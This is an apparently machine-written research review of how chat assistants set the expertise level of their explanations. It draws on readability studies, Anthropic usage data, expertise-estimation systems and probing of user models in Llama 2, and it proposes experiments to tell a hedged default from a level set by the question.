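People face a similar problem when they talk to several listeners who know different amounts. In *Aim Low*, Yoon and Brown-Schmidt found that speakers tailored their descriptions to the least knowledgeable listener. In *Contextual Integration in Multiparty Audience Design*, the same researchers found that what speakers said reflected a combination of their listeners' perspectives, so speakers may not always attend only to the person who knows least.

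Aiming low is stricter than the cost rule because it ignores how many listeners know little, so one novice among nine experts would set the level. This makes sense when everyone in the group has to follow and the speaker knows who is there. An assistant has one reader and has to guess what that reader knows. If it always aimed low, it would explain renormalisation, a technique in advanced physics, as if to a beginner, though a beginner is very unlikely to have asked about it.

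According to Kalyuga, most teaching materials also assume by default that the learner is a novice. Chat assistants seem to aim higher, at least as far as readability formulas can show, since most of their default answers score between the last years of high school and university. If those defaults are a hedge, they give much more weight to the risk of boring the reader than writers of teaching materials apparently do.

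### Telling a hedge from a fixed level

If a model uses layers because it is uncertain about the reader, it should use more of them when it is less certain and drop them once it knows who is asking. People do something similar. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* summarises research in which speakers used shorter and simpler utterances with listeners who shared their knowledge. In *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, people who described abstract shapes for someone else used more words than those who described them for themselves, and strangers identified the shapes more accurately from the longer descriptions.

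The ELI-Why results show little sign of layering. A layered answer should be longer than one written for a single kind of reader, but GPT-4's default explanations were shorter than those it wrote for high-school graduates. However, the prompt asked for concise explanations, which may have discouraged layering, and an explanation that hedges by aiming at a single level doesn't have to be long.

Researchers could test whether layering is a hedge by changing only what a model is told about its audience. They could ask a model the same medical questions in three imaginary apps, one used only by patients, one only by nurses and one by both equally. Judges could record whether each answer opens with a plain summary and how many terms it defines. A hedging model should use the most layers in the mixed app. If it used just as many in the app for nurses, the layering would probably be a stylistic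 habit rather than a response to uncertainty.

Varying the mix of readers would also distinguish a single-level hedge from a default that fits the typical user. Suppose an answer that is too hard is four times as bad as one that is too easy, so that *a*/(*a* + *b*) is 20%. In an app where 30% of users are patients and the rest are nurses, a model that hedges would write for the patients, but it would write for the nurses if the share of patients fell to 10%. A model that writes for its typical user would write for the nurses in both cases.

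## The view that there is no fixed default and the question sets the level

An assistant may explain gauge symmetry at a more advanced level than it explains flags, even if it infers nothing about who is asking. Children's books, quiz sites and general encyclopaedias explain why countries have flags, while most explanations of gauge symmetry are in lecture notes and on physics forums. A model that learned to continue such texts in pretraining might answer each question in the style and vocabulary people usually use to answer it. On this view, the model has no default level, and a question's wording affects the level of the answer in the same way as its topic does.

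Suppose, in an invented example, that 80% of the answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in a model's training text come from pages for general readers and 20% from physics courses. For "How does Rayleigh scattering account for the sky's colour?", the shares are reversed. A beginner can follow 90% of the answers on general pages but only 5% of those from physics courses. If the model answers as its training text would, the chance that a beginner can follow the answer is:

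plain question: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%

technical question: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%

The calculation leaves out what the person asking knows, so a physicist who types the plain question will probably get an answer for beginners, and a ten-year-old who copies the technical one out of a book will probably get an answer for physics students.

Some findings on default answers fit this view. The reading ease of GPT-4's explanations changed more with the subject of the question than with a switch from a high-school to a PhD reader. Joshi and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave some of its oversimplified answers to questions resembling posts on "Explain Like I'm Five". ChatGPT's reading grade also varied widely between medical topics. But the question can't be the only influence, because chatbots that received the same medical questions differed by up to five reading grades.

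### Prompts and answers on Claude.ai

Anthropic (2026) comes closest to asserting this view in *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and had its Sonnet 4.5 model estimate the years of schooling needed to understand the user's prompts and, separately, Claude's answers. The average estimates for prompts and for answers had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states.

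Anthropic concludes that Claude can give highly sophisticated answers but "tends to do so only when users input sophisticated prompts". It adds that this depends on how a company trains and instructs its model, since another model could have instructions to always write for middle-school students. The view also holds that Claude makes no judgement about the user, but this is a hypothesis that Anthropic does not assert.

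When applied to answers, this measure approximates the expertise the model assumes in its reader, because it estimates what someone must know to follow the text. It is a weaker guide to the user's expertise when applied to prompts, because users can paste in text they don't understand. A patient, for example, might paste in a biopsy report that takes a medical education to follow.

Anthropic also reports that requests for help with software took about 13.8 years of schooling to understand, and so did Claude's answers to them. For requests about managing everyday life, both figures were between 9.1 and 9.4 years. The figures match closely, but they are averages for whole topics, so they don't show whether Claude gives a simpler answer to someone who asks about software in simple words.

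### How topics alone could produce the match

The correlations across countries and states have the same weakness. Suppose people ask about only two topics, software and household matters. Half of the software prompts are worded plainly and take 11 years of schooling to understand, and half are worded technically and take 17. For household prompts, the figures are 6 and 12. Every software answer takes 14 years of schooling to understand and every household answer takes 9, however the user words the prompt. Suppose also that three regions of equal size differ only in how often people ask about software.

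| Region | Prompts about software | Average for prompts (years) | Average for answers (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 50% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| C | 80% | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The correlation between the regional averages is 1, although wording never affects the answers. A software question in plain words (11 years) even gets a harder answer than a household question in technical words (12 years). Across all the individual conversations the correlation is still 0.64, so data on individuals wouldn't solve the problem unless researchers also compared prompts on the same topic.

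Anthropic found that people in different countries ask for different things, with coursework more common in poorer countries and personal use more common in richer ones. Its main measure of a task's complexity is the schooling needed to understand the prompt. It checked this measure by comparing occupations, and those with higher estimates tended to have a larger share of workers with degrees. This supports using the measure to compare tasks, but not to compare two people with the same task.

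Sonnet 4.5 rated both sides of the conversation, which could also inflate the correlation. If it associates code with a university education, it will give high scores to both a prompt and an answer that contain code, even if the explanation around the code is simple. Part of the correlation may also come from answers influencing prompts, because the estimate covers everything the user wrote in the conversation. Someone who learns the word "recursion" from Claude's first answer may use it in their second message.

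Relationships between regional averages can also depend on which regions are compared. In the same data, countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower task success rates, while US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher ones. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February 2026, prompts from people who had signed up at least six months earlier took 6% more schooling to understand than prompts from newer users. Each additional year since signing up was associated with almost one more year of schooling. If Claude's answers match the level of the prompts, experienced users should get more advanced explanations than newcomers.

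Topics could explain this difference too. The types of request with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the least experienced included haikus, sports scores and food for a party. Anthropic also warns that early users may have been different from the start, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Across all users, the average for prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years between November and February, as personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations.

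A method in the March report would reduce the problem. Experienced users' conversations succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, and Anthropic checked whether this was because they brought different tasks. When it compared users within the same narrow task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. The same comparison for years of schooling would show whether a more sophisticated prompt gets a more sophisticated answer when the task stays the same.

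### Harder and easier programming questions

In *Do LLMs Implicitly Determine the Suitable Text Difficulty for Users?*, Gobara, Kamigaito and Watanabe kept to one broad subject, programming. They gave a range of models 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, without mentioning the user's level. They calculated rank correlations between the difficulty of the questions and that of the answers. The table includes NERF, a newer formula that also considers vocabulary and sentence structure.

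| Who answered | Reading ease | Flesch-Kincaid grade | NERF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People on Stack Overflow | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, base model | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Harder questions tended to get harder answers, and the two tuned open models matched the question's difficulty more closely than people did. Even when Gobara and colleagues told GPT-4 to use simple, user-friendly language, the reading ease of its answers still correlated with that of the questions (0.43), about as strongly as without the instruction.

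Gobara and colleagues treat the difficulty of a question as a proxy for how much the user understands. But their 1,000 questions differ in content as well as wording. A question about a memory leak in a large program needs a more complicated answer than one about a missing bracket, whoever asks it. Questions and answers also share code, error messages and library names, which readability formulas count as ordinary words. The difficulty of people's answers also correlated with the difficulty of the questions, at 0.43, and the study can't show how much of that came from judging the asker. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give a model the same question in both easy and difficult language.

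The base models followed the register of a question least closely. This is evidence against the idea that the level comes from continuing text, because models that have had only pretraining might be expected to follow it most closely. The reason may be that base models are bad at stopping. The base version of Llama 2 70B wrote 3,995 characters on average, about twice as many as the chat version, and the difficulty of text that strays from the question will not depend on how the question was written.

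In a second test, models had to write a teacher's next message in online English lessons. Correlations were much weaker, at 0.30 for GPT-4's reading ease and 0.16 for the real teachers'. Many messages were very short, such as "Oh wow, that sounds intense!", and it is hard to tell from a five-word reply what its writer expects the learner to know.

### Copying a user's words

A model can copy a user's vocabulary without assuming more expertise. If someone asks what causes a myocardial infarction, the model might answer, "A myocardial infarction happens when a clot stops blood from reaching part of the heart." This repeats the medical name for a heart attack but requires no other medical knowledge. If someone asks about a heart attack, the model might answer, "Heart attacks usually follow plaque rupture and coronary thrombosis," which uses the everyday name but assumes the user knows what plaque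 rupture and coronary thrombosis are.

Repeating a long medical name from the question, such as "postpartum depression", raises an answer's grade level on readability formulas. Part of the match between difficult questions and difficult answers could therefore come from this repetition.

Models often repeat their users' words. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied logs of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Her measure is the chance that a reply contains a word when the previous message contained it, minus the chance that a reply contains it in general. For common nouns in English, the average was 0.442 for ChatGPT's replies to users and 0.141 for users' replies to ChatGPT. For function words, such as pronouns and articles, the figures were only 0.068 and 0.035. The scores did not consistently rise or fall over a conversation.

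The noun figure probably reflects the topic to some extent, since it is hard to answer a question about a contract without writing "contract". For languages with a suitable dictionary, Blevins included only nouns that have synonyms, so that the writer had at least some choice in using each one. She notes that her lists may still reflect the subjects people discussed. Function words are a cleaner measure of style because they appear in text about anything, but they are the least informative about expertise because beginners and specialists both use "the" and "not".

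In an earlier experiment, *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models replace one speaker in conversations from everyday dialogues, films and radio interviews, then compared the models' replies with the original speaker's. In 79% of the cases tested, the models reused significantly more of the previous message's words than the person had. Instruction-tuned models generally copied style less than base models, although they repeated more proper nouns.

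For difficulty, Gobara and colleagues found the opposite. The tuned models matched the difficulty of the question more closely. The studies used different models and texts, but the contrast suggests that matching a user's difficulty involves more than copying style. Neither study measured how much knowledge the answers assumed. A better measure would count the technical terms that the user had not used and the answer does not define.

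### What one question reveals about the asker

A supporter of this view can argue that a single question rarely contains enough information to judge the user's expertise. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o exam questions from two collections and told it to label the asker's expertise or choose "unknown", repeating this five times for each question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, agreement between runs was 41 for one collection and 31 for the other. GPT-4o chose "unknown" 28% of the time for the first collection and 83% for the second.

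If GPT-4o can't consistently identify who is asking, its answers may not depend on a fixed assumption about the asker. But this was a hard test, because an exam question contains none of the asker's own wording. A model may also use information about a user that it doesn't report when asked for a label, so some researchers look for that information in models' internal activations.

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) got better results with real users. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each question from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 estimated these ratings from the text of each question, with an average error of 0.488. Always guessing "novice" would have given an error of about 0.95, because just over half of the ratings were novice.

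However, GPT-4.1 also received ten examples of the same student's questions and ratings. If these showed that a student felt expert in chemistry and lost in business, the model could make a good guess at the next rating from the question's topic. Adding data on how the student typed reduced the error to 0.398, partly because more expert students typed technical terms faster and more evenly. Chat assistants normally receive only the finished message, so they can't use typing speed to distinguish a term the user knows from one the user is copying.

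### What the view predicts

People with different expertise tend to ask different questions, so a question's topic is evidence about the asker. A model that carefully judged its users' expertise would also explain gauge symmetry at a higher level than flags. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) ran into this problem when it tested explanations for several audiences, including children, using scientific questions written by experts. The paper notes that a child is unlikely to ask about "ways to perform optomechanical cooling", and leaves questions that vary by audience to future work.

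A useful test needs cases where the wording of the question suggests a different level of expertise from the one the user has. If the question sets the level, rewriting it in technical language should raise the level of the answer as much as a true sign of expertise does. Researchers could compare these three messages.

| Message | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Why does my blood pressure drop when I stand up? | Plain wording, no sign of expertise |
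| What is the pathophysiology of orthostatic hypotension? | The same question in technical wording |
| Sensors in my neck arteries should make my heart speed up and my blood vessels tighten when I stand. Why does my blood pressure still drop? | Plain wording, with a sign of real knowledge |

This view predicts that the second message will get an answer at least as advanced as the third. A model that judges what the user knows should instead give the third a more advanced answer, because fewer people can describe the mechanism than can copy a medical term.

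The view also predicts that a novice who pastes in jargon will get an answer written for experts. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can appear expert by copying a technical question from the web, though they did not test how this affects the answers. Researchers could test it by comparing two versions of a question that differ by one word. The first could be, "My orthostatic hypotension means my blood pressure falls when I stand. What's the pathophysiology?" The second would replace "falls" with "rises", which shows that the user has misunderstood the term. If vocabulary and topic set the level, both versions should get equally advanced answers, apart from the sentence that corrects the mistake.

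If a model gave a simpler answer to the version of the question that contains a mistake, vocabulary and topic alone could not be setting the level. The model might still only be continuing text, because people on forums often answer confused questions more simply, and a model could learn that pattern. But it would then be responding to evidence of what the user understands, which is hard to distinguish from making a judgement about the user.

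## How fast and how far the level moves when a cue appears

A user who gets an explanation at the wrong level can ask for a simpler or more advanced one. This request is the strongest cue because it names the level. A statement such as "I'm a nurse" is weaker because the model still has to work out what a nurse knows about the subject. A question with no such statement is weaker still. Researchers have studied these cues with different questions and measures, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

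### Asking for a level outright

The first large tests of explicit requests for a reading level came from medicine. In *ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google Bard, and Microsoft Bing to Improve Health Literacy* (2023), Amin, Mayes and colleagues asked chatbots to explain up to 288 childhood conditions, first without specifying a level and then at each grade from first to twelfth. They graded each answer by averaging four readability formulas, and the table gives the median grades.

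| Chatbot | "Explain", no level | First-grade level | Sixth-grade level | Twelfth-grade level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| Bing | 11.1 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Bard | 9.9 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

Every chatbot wrote more simply when asked for first-grade text, but none came close to first grade. Bing hardly changed, while ChatGPT-4 changed the most. ChatGPT-4's default answers were already above twelfth grade, so a request for twelfth grade should have made them simpler. Instead, they became almost two grades harder, perhaps because ChatGPT-4 associated a "twelfth-grade reading level" with difficult text.

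ChatGPT-4 adjusted its level less when Amin and colleagues named a reader than when they named a reading level. Its median was 7.9 for an explanation "to a first grader" and 6.1 for one "at a first-grade reading level". For twelfth grade, the medians were 13.6 and 16.0.

The answers probably missed the first-grade reading level partly because long names such as "pectus excavatum" (a sunken breastbone) sharply raise the score of a short answer. ChatGPT-4's first-grade answers had a median of 53 words.

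In *Evaluation of Generative Language Models in Personalizing Medical Information*, Spina (2024) described a patient with diabetes or high blood pressure to language models and changed only the patient's education. GPT-4's answers averaged a reading level of grade 6.3 for a patient with a sixth-grade education, 6.7 for eighth grade, 11.1 for high school and 17.0 for a bachelor's degree. The difference between sixth and eighth grade was too small to distinguish from random variation, but the difference between high school and a degree was almost six grades. Spina concludes that the models sorted patients into three broad tiers of easy, medium and difficult. The evidence is limited to 80 answers about two diseases, but it suggests that the reading level of GPT-4's answers rose in jumps as the patient's education increased.

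A request for simpler text can also cost information, as it did when GPT-3 simplified research summaries for August and colleagues.

### Explicit requests to newer models

Some later models simplify more than requested. Qiu and colleagues asked 25 models to answer patients' questions at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 with no medical jargon. Fifteen of them, including every GPT and Gemini model, averaged below grade 6 on all four types of question. GPT-4.1 averaged between 3.7 and 4.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged above the requested grade, between 7.7 and 9.4. Qiu and colleagues write that the models often made their answers too complex, but in their results the answers were more often too simple.

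Progress since 2023 doesn't fully explain this difference, because both studies tested GPT-4. It wrote at grade 8.9 when Amin and colleagues asked for sixth grade, and between grades 4.1 and 4.9 for Qiu and colleagues. Their study used a different formula, asked about everyday topics such as quitting smoking, and also told the model to avoid jargon. Those differences apparently matter as much as the choice of model.

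Many models went past the target grade, but none removed medical terms entirely. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions asking for health advice. To measure accuracy, the researchers had a second model use each answer to solve a multiple-choice question.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 7.6 | 4.1% | 72% |
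| Asked for grade 6 and no jargon | 5.2 | 2.7% | 73% |
| Further training towards that target | 5.4 | 1.4% | 65% |

The request removed about a third of the medical terms without reducing accuracy. Further training removed half of the rest, but the answers also lost information. In one example, a trained model mentioned statins but grouped the other kinds of cholesterol drug together. Some of the remaining terms were therefore useful, and a model that defined them would have helped a patient more than one that left them out.

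The models in that study date from spring 2025 or earlier. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received a scientific question with an expert's answer, and rewrote the answer for five audiences in a single response. One set of audiences ran from a college student to a senior researcher, and the other from a child to an expert. The paper checked whether three measures rose with each step up in expertise: jargon (the share of words outside the Dale-Chall list), the number of separate facts, and length.

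| Share of questions with a rise at all four steps | Jargon, college student to senior researcher | Jargon, child to expert | Facts, child to expert | Length, child to expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% | 36% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% | 46% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Thinking | 46% | 80% | 41% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% | 37% | 98% |

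All of these figures except GPT-5.1's 5% for jargon are better than chance. The paper calls GPT-5.1's 51% for facts "close to chance level", but if each of the four steps were a coin toss, all four would go up only 6% of the time. Even GPT-5.1's jargon rose from the college student's version to the junior PhD student's for 95% of questions, but it rose from the postdoctoral researcher's to the senior researcher's for only 28%. People might also disagree about how those last two readers differ.

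The models changed length far more easily than anything else. But in one of the paper's examples, Claude's version for a more expert reader was longer because it explained a term in simple language.

All this suggests that models have more room to move down than up. In the figures Joshi and colleagues report for everyday questions, for example, the default explanations of GPT-4 and Qwen were closer in reading ease to their PhD versions than to their elementary ones. If the default is already close to the hardest prose a model normally writes, a specialist who asks for a more advanced explanation will get one that scores only slightly harder on readability formulas. Its depth and the background it assumes could still change without affecting the score.

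Readers notice these shifts only some of the time. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a model wrote explanations of automated task plans for AI experts, experts in the plan's field, and non-experts. For construction plans, participants identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time, close to the 50% match in ELI-Why. They did worst with the explanations for non-experts, at 36.7%. Text written for beginners seems particularly hard to recognise, which is a problem if beginners are the readers most likely to need it.

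### Saying something about yourself

Most people are more likely to mention their job, or say they are new to a subject, than to state their level as a school grade. A clean test of this cue would change only the sentence that contains it.

Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues came close to testing this in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, using pictures of landmarks. They based the test on a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark, in which New Yorkers named a building when talking to someone who knew the city and described its slanted roof to someone who didn't. Psychologists call this adjustment audience design. The models saw a picture of a landmark in New York or San Francisco, along with a statement that the user either lived and worked in that city or lived in an isolated region outside the United States and had never been abroad.

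| Model | Words, user knows the city | Words, user has never been abroad | Proper nouns, knows the city | Proper nouns, never abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 88 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 126 | 165 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51 | 64 | 4% | 1% |

One sentence about the user changed the next answer. The models used 17% to 31% more words for the user who didn't know the city, and at most half the share of proper nouns. This is a change in assumed background, because "Rockefeller Plaza" is a useful description only for someone who knows the place. However, the sentence about that user also indicated that they came from an isolated region. A model might infer that such a person has less schooling or weaker English, and write more for that reason.

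The effect depended on what the user wanted to do with the description. When the user planned to retell it to other people, proper nouns fell from 4.4% of GPT-4o's words to 0.3%. When the user wanted to draw the picture, the difference in length nearly disappeared for GPT-4o and Gemini. Someone drawing a building needs to know what it looks like whether or not they recognise its name, so ignoring the cue was sensible here. A user's mention of their background shouldn't always change the explanation.

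A nurse knows many medical terms but may not know the physiology behind them, so the right answer for a nurse could use more jargon without assuming much more background knowledge. Researchers could test what models do by sending the same question about blood pressure with "I'm a nurse", "I'm new to this", "I'm an electrician" or no introduction. The electrician version serves as a control, because any personal introduction might change the tone or length of an answer. Nurses could then judge whether the answer meant for them would suit a cardiologist better.

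The same four introductions could precede a question about an overheating car engine. A nurse should get the same explanation as the person who is new to cars. If the model gave the nurse a more technical one, it would be treating a profession as a sign of general education, which might be a reasonable basis for guessing the nurse's vocabulary but is a bad one for guessing what the nurse knows about engines.

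Researchers could adapt a design from *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark. A model chooses one of five ready-made explanations of a topic, ranked by complexity, for a learner whose gender and regional background vary while the learning goal stays the same. Replacing gender and region with jobs would make it easy to test, across the benchmark's 928 topics, whether a learner's job changes the level the model chooses. The test would only cover choices among existing explanations, and a model that picks the right text for a nurse may still write its own at a different level.

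### When there is only the question

If the user doesn't request a level or give personal details, the model can infer their expertise only from their wording and topic. Cao and Huang had GPT-4o judge 50 exam questions from each of two collections. It judged each question five times, and its answers for the same question often differed.

Cao and Huang also tried taking a majority vote over several judgements, which raised agreement between runs from 41 to 85 on one collection and from 31 to 75 on the other. Higher agreement doesn't mean the judgements were more accurate, since a model that always answered "unknown" would agree with itself every time, and the vote on the second collection was "unknown" 87% of the time. In a later experiment with known levels, GPT-4o was right in 16% and 20% of cases when it judged from the question alone, while random guessing among the five levels would be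 right 20% of the time.

Even that result is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than it appears, because the researchers assigned each user's level of expertise separately from the wording of the question. If a novice and an expert ask the same question in the same words, no method that uses only the question can tell them apart. The results with students in ExPerT suggest that real users' wording does contain some information about their expertise.

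Models can also miss differences in how much knowledge a question requires. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite patients' questions so that they required more medical knowledge, then asked four open models to sort the versions. All four were poor at recognising the ones that required the most knowledge.

### Asking the user first

Cao and Huang's system, PASSING, estimates a user's level by asking questions. It first drafts an answer and lists the concepts someone would need to follow it. It then chooses what to ask about, and how to phrase the question so that the user won't mind answering. For example, it might ask someone who wants to know how vaccines work what they think an antibody does. It keeps asking until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit, then writes an answer for the level it has estimated.

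The system learned how to question people by practising on simulated users, which were language models playing people at five levels of expertise, each with a list of concepts they were supposed to know. Some simulated users refused to answer, so the system also had to learn to avoid tiresome questioning.

With new simulated users, PASSING asked 1.2 questions on average and identified the right level in 77% to 87% of cases, compared with 16% to 22% for methods that asked nothing. The average gain was 288%, which makes PASSING almost four times as accurate as those methods, though Cao and Huang describe it as nearly a threefold improvement.

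However, the simulated users were unusually easy to classify, because their behaviour followed the same descriptions of the five levels that the system used to classify them. When ten graduate students in computer science and AI acted out the levels instead, accuracy was between 56% and 77%. The students also had a guide to each level and a list of what they should know. Neither experiment tested what happens when real novices bluff or wrongly believe that they understand antibodies, as some might.

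A better estimate of the level also improved the answers surprisingly little. With GPT-4o, simulated users rated the adapted answers 3.83 and 3.87 out of 5 for comprehensibility on the two collections, compared with 3.69 and 3.67 for answers from the version that asked nothing. The people acting out the levels reported gains of more than a point, but they compared PASSING with a different method that relied on users' earlier conversations. It is hard to tell from these results how much a correct level helps someone who actually needs it.

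Asking first also adds 1.2 exchanges on average, including for people who would have been happy with the default. If users said "simpler, please" when they got lost, that would add one exchange, and only for those who needed it. The best argument for asking first is that many people don't notice they have misunderstood, or are too embarrassed to say so. It hardly seems worthwhile for a question about why the sky is blue, but it might be for one about a drug dose.

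### How someone types

ExPerT adds typing behavior as a cue. Park and colleagues recorded how long each key stayed down, the gaps between keys, the number of backspaces and the typing speed. From these patterns alone, GPT-4.1 estimated the 40 students' expertise with an average error of 0.79 on the five-level scale, which was worse than from the text alone. Combining the two gave the best estimates, slightly better than those from the text alone.

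Typing data helped most when the wording was misleading. One student, an expert in computer science, asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two methods of scheduling tasks on a computer. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 classified this as a novice's request for an overview. It chose the correct label when it also had data showing that the student typed the technical terms steadily. But people type differently, and the method worked less well when the labelled examples came from other students. A motor impairment or an unfamiliar keyboard could also make an expert look like a beginner.

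In the main study, students gave answers an average rating of 3.71 out of 5 when the model had no information about their level, and 4.36 when it had the level they reported themselves. Sixteen of them later rated new answers, written by GPT-5.3, to questions they had asked before. This time, one version used the level ExPerT predicted.

| Student's own rating of their expertise | Number of questions | No level given | Self-reported level | Predicted level |
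| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, the predicted level gave about nine-tenths of the improvement that the self-reported level did. Telling GPT-5.3 that a user was intermediate made almost no difference to the ratings, as one would expect if it already wrote for intermediate readers by default. Copilot's answers also suited intermediate readers most often.

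If the default suited intermediate students, they should have liked it much more than the others did, but they rated it only slightly higher (3.66, against 3.49 to 3.60). Perhaps the instructions for writing to an intermediate user were not very good. With 16 students, the difference could also be chance. Still, both novices and experts preferred an answer adapted to them, so the default was not ideal for either.

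### Later turns and memory

All the experiments with explicit requests measured the next answer, so a strong cue can take effect within one turn. They did not test whether the new level lasted, or how many follow-up questions a model needs before it infers the level without an explicit request.

Ryskin and colleagues ran three-turn conversations in which GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo described the same five pictures in a different order each turn. People tend to get briefer in this situation as they settle on short names for things. The models also got briefer, with GPT-4o's answers shrinking by about 40 words from the first turn to the second and GPT-4-turbo's by 68. But the user's messages had also been getting shorter. When the researchers kept the messages at a constant length, GPT-4-turbo's answers shrank by only 34 words and GPT-4o's hardly at all.

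The models may therefore have been matching the length of the messages more than tracking what the user had learned. The later messages also asked for less, since the first asked what each picture showed and the second asked only how the pictures were arranged. If a chatbot's answers get shorter or simpler during a conversation, it may not have changed the level of expertise it assumes.

Some users state the level they want instead of waiting for the model to adjust. In the user study for *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, seven of the 16 participants did this in a follow-up message. Thirteen found the complexity of the ordinary chat's answers inconsistent. Most participants were researchers exploring an unfamiliar subject, who may be better than other people at noticing the problem and asking for what they need.

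The right level can also change during a conversation. Some students in ExPerT rated their own expertise higher as they became familiar with a topic, and lower when they ran into something unexpected. A model that fixed the level after the first message would gradually become wrong about them.

To measure speed, researchers would need conversations that are identical except for a cue at the second message, such as "I've never studied biology". The later messages should be the same length and contain no further cues. Judges could count how many technical terms each answer leaves undefined, and compare the count with two other conversations: one with no cue, and one in which the user asks for a beginner's explanation every time. The share of the possible change that has happened by a given turn is then:

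recalibration = (no cue − cue) ÷ (no cue − repeated request)

Suppose the third answer leaves eight terms undefined with no cue, five with the cue and two with repeated requests. Recalibration is (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 2), or 50%. A figure above 100% would mean the model had overshot, and the effect would be fading if the figure fell over the following turns. The same test with "I teach biology" would show whether models raise the level as quickly as they lower it.

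Memory and custom instructions, which are notes that a user saves for every conversation, can supply the same cue each time. The cue then need not fade, but it may not apply to the question at hand. Park and colleagues tested several existing methods that estimate expertise from a general profile or earlier conversation. These methods had average errors of 1.16 to 1.35 levels, worse than the 0.95 from guessing "novice" every time. The error fell to 0.49 when the estimate used ten earlier questions from the same student, each labelled with a level.

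The comparison is a little unfair, because the other methods did not receive those labels. Still, it suggests that "knows chemistry, new to accounting" would be much more useful to remember than "student". Researchers could check this by putting "I'm a nurse" in the settings, an earlier conversation, or the current message, and then asking the assistant in each case about blood pressure and about the car.

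## Whether models hold a picture of the user's expertise

An assistant might explain things at an intermediate level because its internal state includes what amounts to a guess that the user finished school, or because training left it with a habit of writing that way. The answers could look identical in both cases. If the question sets the level, the model doesn't need to guess who the reader is. A default level that fits the typical user, or one that is a compromise between several possible readers, more naturally suggests that the model holds an estimate of who is reading, which it can revise when it gets a cue.

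The suggestion is weak, because training could produce a style that suits typical users, or pleases raters, without the model estimating the user's expertise. Finding such an estimate would count against the strictest form of the question view, on which the model makes no judgement about the user. It wouldn't show which of the other three views is right.

### How probes and steering work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activations. The last token's activations matter most here because they contain information from the earlier text and the model uses them to produce the next token.

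A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To build one for education, researchers collect conversations labelled with the user's education, run each through the model, and save the last token's activations, h, at one layer. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates, for example, college-educated users from the rest:

P(college) = σ(w · h)

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ turns that sum into a probability. The researchers test the probe on conversations it wasn't trained on. A high score means the activations contain information about education, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

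Steering tests whether the model's answers depend on it. Researchers choose a direction, v, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations, and add a multiple of it while the model writes:

new h = h + N × v

The direction can be the probe's own weights. If the answers change as they would for a user with more education, the direction affects what the model writes.

### A user model in Llama 2

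In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with users' characteristics, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate conversations by role-playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The 4,500 conversations in the education set covered three levels: some schooling, high school, and college and beyond.

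The researchers trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence about the user's education, added after the last message. Control probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer. The reading probes identified the four characteristics with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and the control probes with 0.91 to 0.96.

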